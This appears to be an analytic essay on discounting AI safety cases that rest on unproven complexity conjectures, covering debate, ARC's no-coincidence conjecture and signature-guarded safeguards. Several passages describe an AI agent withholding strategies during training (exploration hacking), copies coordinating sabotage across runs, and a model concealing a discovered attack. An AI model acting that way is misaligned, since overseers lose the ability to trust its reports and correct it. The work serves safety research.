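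The argument has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being right most of the time, the error rate stays low during use, and the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. These claims depend on many assumptions, and the table sorts the main ones by what it would take to establish them.

| Assumption | Kind | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
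| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game almost perfectly | Mathematical | Training can't produce the debaters the argument needs |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument and counterargument | Mathematical | Obfuscated arguments can win |
| Training can find near-perfect play in a realistic time | Partly mathematical, partly empirical | The debaters may settle for poor or dishonest play |
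| The arguments for most relevant answers are stable | Empirical | Debate rejects many correct answers |
| The agent doesn't hold back good strategies during training | Empirical | Good results in training don't show that the agent is honest |
| Examining every argument would lead to the truth | Empirical | Debate efficiently reproduces wrong answers |
| Human judges, and the models that imitate them, make few systematic errors | Empirical | Training rewards convincing falsehoods |
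| Continued training keeps the error rate low | Deployment condition | The agent may become less honest during use |
| Serious harm takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate | Deployment condition | A few errors may be enough for a disaster |

None of these is a hardness assumption. A theorem about prover-estimator debate, published after the sketch, covers much of the first two rows, but it shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Proving every mathematical claim would still leave most of the table unsupported.

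The fifth assumption seems especially doubtful. An agent might avoid using a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never rewards using it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule it out reliably. Their belief that it is the main obstacle to near-perfect play is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the space for evidence blank, both for this belief and for stability.

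The safety case depends heavily on the deployment conditions. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, the company should expect about ten bad actions, so it has to show that effective sabotage would take many more. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible. If copies of the agent could coordinate across 100 runs, the company would have to allow for about 1,000 bad actions instead of ten.

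The argument doesn't work where a single action could cause a disaster, because retraining the agent afterwards would come too late. Buhl and colleagues conclude that even for their less dangerous example the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to check neural networks by explaining their behaviour instead of judging their answers. It wants explanations that a computer can use even if no person can understand them. It expects such explanations to exist because of a principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

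ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. The circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

With $n=10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$. Yet a circuit that flips every bit produces none, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

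The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking program $V$ with two features:

- For every circuit that has the property, some explanation of polynomial length makes $V$ accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes $V$ accept.

Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think that is false, so the explanations have to be weaker than proofs.

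ARC gives an example of how an explanation could mislead. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no pattern. About 37% of such circuits have the property by chance. $V$ has to accept all of these, but the only structure an explanation could use is the untouched bits, which the other 63% also have. $V$ would therefore probably accept those circuits too.

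ARC wants to use explanations to detect when a network produces an output for an unusual reason, and to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. Both would help a safety team whose red team can't think of every attack. But an accepted explanation would only be evidence that a system is safe, not proof. The 99% figure is for random circuits, so the team can't use it to determine how often $V$ would be wrong about a trained network. Even if a good explanation exists, finding it could be very hard.

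ARC says it may lose faith in its approach and change direction if the conjecture is false. Even if the conjecture is true, it may never be proved. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit with no structure has the property by chance. ARC still hopes to find a particular $V$ that probably works.

None of the 2026 proofs and refutations described so far settles the conjecture, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists proving it as an open problem. The Alignment Forum post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version, together with one further assumption, implies much stronger versions. Someone who is sure of that assumption can't coherently be more confident in the weakened version than in the stronger ones.

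### Proofs that rely on a model of the world

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system will act safely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach that uses a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

The resulting theorem has the form "if the world model is accurate, the system is safe". The condition is a claim about the physical world, so mathematicians can't prove it as they might prove a conjecture. An engineer could have written a valid proof that Fukushima Daiichi would keep its power in any tsunami of up to 6.1 metres, but the 2011 tsunami was higher. If the world model is wrong, the system may be dangerous even though the proof is valid, so the safety case needs separate evidence for the model.

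*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI systems write software together with proofs that it meets its specification. A simple program could check these proofs, and secure hardware could block software that lacks one. Such a proof doesn't have to assume that any computational problem is hard. However, the hardware would normally use digital signatures to check that instructions are genuine, and the security of those signatures depends on a hardness assumption. If that assumption failed in practice, an attacker might be able to replace the rules that the hardware enforces without finding a mistake in any proof.

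### Hardness assumptions as obstacles

Some results about the limits of inspecting or filtering AI systems also assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. So if a hardness assumption is false, this can remove an obstacle to safety as well as a guarantee. If factoring were easy in practice, the company in the signature example would lose its protection against forgery, but an honest debater could refute the argument about RSA-2048.

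Refuting the assumption behind an impossibility result might not provide a working inspection method, just as refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) might not make formulas of practical size easier to solve. A practical algorithm would be more useful, but attackers could use it too.

A safety team should also use the same credence in an assumption wherever it appears. Suppose a safety case needs both a signature scheme that is secure only if a problem is hard and an inspection method that works only if the same problem is easy. A team that had credence 0.9 that the problem is hard and treated the two safeguards as independent would calculate a 9% chance that both work. The correct figure is zero, because the problem can't be both hard and easy.

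### How well the theorems describe trained networks

The debate theorems describe ideal players, but a company has to use whatever players its training produces. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training would find near-perfect play. Efficient methods can find such play in simple games in which a computer can list every situation and choose a move for each. A neural network can't treat situations separately, because changing its weights to improve its play in one debate also affects its play in others.

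The theorem about prover-estimator debate also concerns average results over a fixed distribution of questions. The guarantee no longer applies if the questions in use differ from those in training, so the safety case has to include continued training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge a similar weakness in their 2023 theorems, which assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. They say this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do.

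UK AISI asks complexity theorists to work on several of these gaps, including whether Bob needs as much computation as the current bound allows and whether there is a practical way to construct him. It suspects that the exponential-time procedure in the existing proof is necessary in general, so it also asks for natural assumptions, possibly new conjectures, under which a polynomial-time procedure would work. A safety team could reasonably prefer a theorem that depends on a plausible conjecture but gives a usable strategy over an unconditional theorem whose strategy nobody can find.

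Other requests concern how people actually argue. Most arguments have at least one unstable step, such as deciding what the question means, where a mistake ruins everything that follows. The current theory assumes that both debaters know which steps are unstable, which UK AISI calls "unrealistic for natural language debates". UK AISI hopes to prove that accidental mistakes at these steps do less damage than deliberate ones, so that a weaker stability condition would be enough to protect against deliberate mistakes.

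UK AISI also wants better ways to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Fifty studies that an AI system cites may share a hidden flaw, and the system might have chosen them because of it. The separate lines of argument in a safety case may also share a hidden flaw.

Many questions about research strategy have no answer that anyone can show to be correct, and the current theorems guarantee nothing for these questions. UK AISI would like a theorem showing that debate at least brings out the system's honest best guess. With such a theorem, the system could not gain by hiding what it knew, though a dangerous plan could still win approval if the system wrongly believed it was safe.

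Experiments with language models give some support to debate. According to Buhl and colleagues, debates have made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as the text of a story. By 2025 researchers had not found this benefit when the judges had nearly as much information as the debaters. The safety case needs debate to work in the second situation too, because people overseeing a superhuman system may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow its reasoning.

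## How to calculate the discount

A safety team discounts a conditional guarantee by lowering its confidence in it to allow for the chance that the conjecture is false or does not apply. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for the risk of global catastrophes that also works here. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

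Let $F$ be the failure that the safety case has to rule out, and $H$ the operational claim that nobody can solve the underlying problem at the size in use during the deployment. Then

$$P(F)=P(F\mid H)\,P(H)+P(F\mid \lnot H)\,P(\lnot H).$$

The theorem gives only $P(F\mid H)$, the probability of failure if $H$ is true. The team has to supply its own credence in $H$, and the probability of failure if $H$ is false depends on the rest of the system. The conjecture affects the calculation only through the team's credence in $H$.

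Doubt about a theorem's assumptions could in principle raise or lower a risk estimate. When the theorem puts the risk close to zero, doubt nearly always raises the overall estimate, because almost any other value is higher.

### Why a stronger theorem barely helps

Take the company in the signature example. Suppose a theorem shows that, if $H$ is true, the chance of a catastrophe from a forged instruction is at most one in a million. The team's credence in $H$ is 0.9. If a catastrophe is certain when $H$ is false, the total risk is

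$$10^{-6}\times 0.9+1\times 0.1\approx 0.1.$$

Nearly all of this risk comes from doubt about $H$. A theorem with a bound of one in a trillion would still leave the total risk at about 0.1, but halving the doubt about $H$ would halve it.

Cryptographic theorems often have bounds such as $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a similarly small probability, below $10^{-40}$, that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate.

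More testing has the same limit. Bloomfield and Littlewood show in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004) that if assessors have a 1% doubt about whether their tests resemble real use, no number of further tests of the same kind can guarantee a total doubt below 1%.

The company can often do more about the chance of harm if $H$ is false. Suppose that, if somebody could factor the key, there would be a 10% chance of an attack on this server during the deployment. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker would get past a second check, and a 20% chance that they would then cause a catastrophe before anyone could stop them. Multiplying these gives 0.001, and the total risk becomes

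$$10^{-6}\times 0.9+0.001\times 0.1\approx 10^{-4}.$$

The risk is a thousand times lower, although the theorem and the credence in $H$ are the same. The calculation works only if each percentage is the probability of an event given that the earlier events have happened. If the second check also relied on factoring, for example, the 5% would have to be 100%.

The team can also accept a weaker theorem in exchange for an assumption that is more likely to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) describes a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. Suppose a weaker assumption would raise the team's credence from 0.9 to 0.95 but loosen the theorem's bound from one in a million to one in 100,000. The total risk would fall from about $10^{-4}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, so the trade is worth making.

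### Errors in the proof

The theorem itself may be wrong, or may describe a different system from the one the company built. Let $e$ be the chance of such an error, and assume it is independent of $H$. If $h$ is the credence in $H$ and $t$ is the theorem's bound, the total risk is

$$P(F)=h(1-e)\,t+h\,e\,b+(1-h)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the chance of failure if $H$ is false and $b$ is the chance of failure if $H$ is true but the proof is wrong. With $e=0.01$ and $a=b=0.001$, the middle term is $9\times10^{-6}$. In the company's case, this is about ten times the risk that the theorem allows for, but less than a tenth of the risk from doubt about $H$.

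Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often published arguments are wrong. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 articles in a large database of biomedical research. The estimated rate rises to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 in a statistical model that assumes every journal gets as much scrutiny as the top ones. Even that range probably understates the rate of serious errors, because journals don't retract every flawed paper. Smaller mistakes are much more common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying.

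Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A 1999 analysis concluded that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

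The case for the collider's safety was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, when people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so $b$ may be far below 1 even if nothing else protects the system.

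Most of these error rates come from medicine and science, and the rates for mathematical proofs may be quite different. Peer review is not enough to establish that a proof is correct. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a supposed proof that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025) object in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible satisfiability algorithms. Computational Complexity (2025) quotes an opinion that publishing the proof was "a complete embarrassment" to the journal, and links to the authors' reply.

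Setting $e$ to 1% seems reasonable for a long proof that only referees have read. It should be much lower for a machine-checked proof, where most of the remaining risk is that the theorem doesn't match the real system.

### What credence a target demands

A team can also start with the highest risk it would accept and work out how sure of $H$ it has to be. Leaving out proof errors, and assuming that the target risk $R$ lies between $t$ and $a$, the credence must be at least

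$$h\ge\frac{a-R}{a-t}.$$

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a target. In its trial safety case, a company called RobotCorp claims that its coding agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The table applies the formula to this target and to the earlier example threshold of 0.1%, with a theorem bound of one in a million.

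| Chance of failure if $H$ is false | Credence needed for a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Credence needed for a risk of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.001 | Any | 90.1% |

With 0.9 credence in $H$ and a 0.001 chance of failure if $H$ is false, the signature company easily meets the looser target and narrowly misses the stricter one. Without its other safeguards, it would need 99.99% credence in $H$ to meet the stricter target. Someone would need a remarkable record of forecasting new attacks to justify that number.

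Ord and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument. A safety team that puts $a$ at 0.001 needs an argument for that number too.

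The remaining doubt can be hard to reduce. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt says he might still see a 3% chance that an AI system is secretly working against its developers, even if all the evidence he expects to have looked good. To reach his example target of 0.25%, the company would need a further argument that shifts the odds by a factor of about 13. He adds that an 80% chance of being safe is much easier to achieve than an 80% chance of *knowing* that one is safe. Someone with 0.9 credence in a conjecture is probably right about it, but can't tell whether this is one of the times they are wrong.

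The calculation is only useful if the team sets the target before seeing the result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation approves a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's own threshold of 0.25. Nothing in the example would stop an organisation from choosing 0.25 after seeing the 0.18.

### Harmless, sudden and gradual failures

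Some refutations make almost no difference to the risk. Suppose a team had credence 0.9 in the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and would have had credence 0.97 in its operational claim if ETH were true and 0.95 if it were false. Its credence in the operational claim was then

$$0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.95=0.968,$$

and the refutation of ETH lowered it to 0.95. If the chance of failure when $H$ is false is 0.001, the risk rises from about $3\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. The team does need a new theorem, though it could have avoided this by starting from one that assumes the operational claim directly.

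An assumption can also fail suddenly and completely, as SIKE's did. Only safeguards that don't depend on advance warning help then. If the company has no other protection, $a$ might be close to 1. A second signature scheme with a 5% chance of failing when the first does would reduce $a$ to 0.05, and the risk to about 0.005. A plan for replacing the first scheme quickly would reduce the risk further only if somebody published the attack.

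When failures are gradual, the company has time to act. Suppose the best attack on its key takes $2^{128}$ steps, and it wants to replace the key before this drops below $2^{80}$. That leaves a margin of 48 bits of security. The company might reserve 26 of those for a single large improvement, because the attack on HAWK-256 lowered the previous estimate by that much. If the other 22 bits erode at 4.2 bits a year, as estimates for lattice schemes did between 2010 and 2020, they will last about five years. Replacing the key takes a year, so the company should start after four.

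A team can divide its doubt among these possibilities instead of using one average. Suppose the 0.1 doubt about $H$ consists of 0.06 for gradual failure, with a 0.001 chance of harm, and 0.04 for sudden failure, with a 0.05 chance. The risk is then

$$0.06\times0.001+0.04\times0.05\approx0.002,$$

and about 97% of it comes from sudden failure. More frequent reviews of key length would hardly change the total, whereas a better backup could cut it substantially.

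### Two arguments that may fail together

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could be decent even if each of its arguments has flaws, provided the arguments are independent. The calculation is the same as for a hybrid of two cryptographic schemes. When two arguments each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 if they are independent, but about 0.053 if a shared cause accounts for half of each argument's risk.

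The shared cause also means that if one argument fails, the chance that the other has failed rises to about 0.53, whereas it would stay at 0.1 if the arguments were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think such dependence is likely in practice, because discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the assessors don't understand the system well in general.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also combine a proof with a statistical test, which is close to what an AI developer with a conditional guarantee and a red team would have. The proof establishes the claim if its assumption is true, and the test gives 90% confidence in the claim if its own assumption is true. The assessors are 90% sure of each assumption, so the proof alone gives 90% confidence and the test alone gives 81%. Together they give 98.1% if the two assumptions are independent, but only 94.5% if there is a 5% chance that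 both are false.

Sometimes a reduction shows exactly how two conjectures depend on each other. Suppose one argument assumes that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm, and another assumes that P ≠ NP. The team assigns probability 0.1 to the first assumption being false and 0.02 to the second. If P = NP, then factoring has a polynomial-time algorithm, so the first argument gives no protection in that case. The probability that both assumptions are false is therefore 0.02, not the 0.002 the team would get by multiplying.

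The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses had a less obvious connection, which was that a fast enough algorithm for the triangle problem would refute both. A team that gave each hypothesis a 0.05 chance of being false might have multiplied the two and calculated a 0.0025 chance that both were false. But if it thought there was a 0.04 chance that such an algorithm existed, the chance that both were false was at least 0.04.

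Even if refuting one conjecture would refute another, a practical attack on the first problem may not yield one on the second. For example, a reduction that multiplies the work by $2^{40}$ can preserve the refutation but make the attack too slow to use. But two problems with no known reduction between them aren't necessarily independent, since a new technique might work on both.

It is safer to choose a second argument designed for the case where the first one fails. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they could shed it, observations of old stars showed that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. For the signature company, a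 good second argument would be that an engineer with a physical key has to approve every change to the safeguards, because that protection doesn't depend on any computation being hard.

### Full credit, no credit or graded credit

No published standard for AI safety cases sets a discount for an unproven conjecture. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines even for assessing confidence in safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. Carmakers and aircraft software developers do have standards that define how much rigour each level of risk requires.

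A team could treat well-tested conjectures as settled by setting $h$ to 1. In the worked example, with $a=0.001$, the risk would then be one in a million. Aaronson came close to this position when he claimed that P ≠ NP would count as a law of nature in another science, though he was talking about research rather than safety cases. Engineers often do the same when they use a standard cipher without estimating the chance that someone will break it. If the rest of a safety case has a 5% chance of being wrong, adding 0.1% for the cipher makes little difference.

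The three central hypotheses of fine-grained complexity were well tested, but all three were refuted in 2026. Even 99.9% credence in an assumption leaves a one in 1,000 chance that it is false, which is too high for a one in 10,000 target if a false assumption would be fatal. Treating the assumption as settled also hides it from whoever has to approve the system, so they are less likely to ask for a backup.

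At the other extreme, a team could give conditional results no credit, setting $h$ to 0. The risk in the example would then be 0.001, the chance that the other safeguards fail. I don't know of anyone who has proposed this specifically for conjectures, but some safety engineering rules give it some support.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models can't secretly pursue their own aims. It concludes that nobody can accept the residual risks while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), purely qualitative methods treat defeaters as all-or-nothing, so they can't express a credence of 0.9.

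Giving a conjecture no credit discards useful information. It treats AES, which has resisted attack for 25 years, the same as a new cipher, so a developer who cares only about passing the review has no reason to choose AES. Setting $h=0$ is still a good preliminary test, because if the system meets its target anyway, the team doesn't have to settle any argument about the conjecture.

Graded credit uses the team's actual credence, which gives a risk of about one in 10,000 in the example. Ord and colleagues take this approach. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough, contested probabilities, arguing that people who must decide have no alternative and that doing nothing is also a decision. The method can greatly change an estimate even for someone who doubts it. Suppose it raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, but someone thinks there is a 90% chance that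 the method is wrong and the original figure should stand. Their estimate should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

The main weakness of graded credit is that small changes in credence can have large effects. Raising the credence from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the estimated risk from a false $H$ by a factor of ten, and the record of past conjectures is too sparse to show which number is right. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an "illusion of rigor". A team under pressure to release a product could easily persuade itself that 0.999 is justified.

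A developer will find it harder to inflate its credence in a conjecture if it first calculates the credence that the safety target requires. If the target requires 0.9 and every reasonable estimate is between 0.95 and 0.99, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the target requires 0.999, the developer should improve its other safeguards instead of arguing for a higher number. Outside reviewers can also write down their own credence before they see the developer's. With these precautions, giving partial credit seems better than giving full credit or none.

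### When the system can search better than its testers

The record of past attacks shows how often people find weaknesses, but not how many exist. This matters when the potential attacker is an AI system that searches better than the people who tested the assumption.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a practical attack on the company's signature scheme exists. If it does, human researchers have a 2% chance of finding it during the deployment, which gives a 0.6% chance that $H$ fails. If the AI system instead has a 50% chance of finding it, the chance that $H$ fails is 15%, or 25 times as high. Decades without a successful attack would justify the 2% estimate for human researchers, but would be a poor guide to the AI system's chance of finding one.

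The counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture gives some idea of how large the difference can be. *Counterexample Machines* (joseluischavezcalva, 2026) recounts that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained it from a language model in one evening.

The system may also have more computing power than the safety team assumed. A data centre that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would complete $2^{80}$ steps in two weeks. If the AI system can use the company's own data centre, the operational claim has to cover an attacker with that much computing power.

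The best way to test the assumption is to have the strongest available models try to refute it. Suppose a separate model, with the same 50% chance of finding an attack if one exists, finds none. The chance that an attack exists falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. If the two models search so similarly that the deployed system would find only 10% of the attacks the tester missed, the chance that $H$ fails because of the system drops from 0.15 to about 0.018. Similarity helps here because the team needs to know what this particular attacker could find, although a second search that repeats the methods of the first is weak evidence for the conjecture itself.

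A failed search for an attack means little if the model barely tried, as happened at first with Anthropic's work on AES. The team could check for this by including schemes with weaknesses that the model can't have read about. If it finds eight weaknesses out of ten, its failure to find one in the real scheme is informative. A model might also find an attack and conceal it, so the team should use models from more than one developer and shouldn't rely on the deployed system to test itself.

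### Expiry dates and reviews

Because doubt about an operational claim grows with time, a conditional guarantee should have an expiry date. Suppose a fairly new scheme has a 6% chance per year of failing, roughly the rate that Bernstein's data suggest. If the chance of harm after a failure is 0.05 and the target risk is 0.001, the team can tolerate a 2% doubt about $H$. The doubt reaches that level after about four months. If there was already a 1% chance at the start that someone secretly had an attack, the guarantee should expire after about two months.

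RobotCorp's claim lasts three months and covers any updates to the coding agent in that time. OpenAI has a longer cycle for a related type of document. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to consider updating the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a model's capabilities change in ways that increase risk.

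Six months is a long time at the current rate of discovery, so some events should lead to a review immediately:

- Someone refutes the conjecture, or another conjecture that a reduction links to it.
- An attack on a weakened version of the scheme improves by more than the team's safety margin allows for.
- A new model clearly outperforms the ones that last tried to refute the assumption.
- The AI system gains new tools, more computing power or access to more of the company's servers.
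- A credible organisation announces a weakness without naming the algorithm, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December.

OpenAI's September guidelines include some of the necessary procedures. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a second team member has to write a dissenting report on each safety case, that every senior reviewer can veto a training run, and that the company should have a plan to pause all affected training at once if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. The dissenting report would be a natural place to record attempts to refute a hardness assumption, including which model made each attempt and how much computation it used.

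The team should also decide in advance what the system will do during a review. The signature company could set its server to reject all changes to the safeguards until the review ends. An attacker with a forged signature would then gain nothing, but the company also couldn't use a signed instruction to tighten the safeguards. It would need another way to shut the AI system down, such as a switch that cuts the power.
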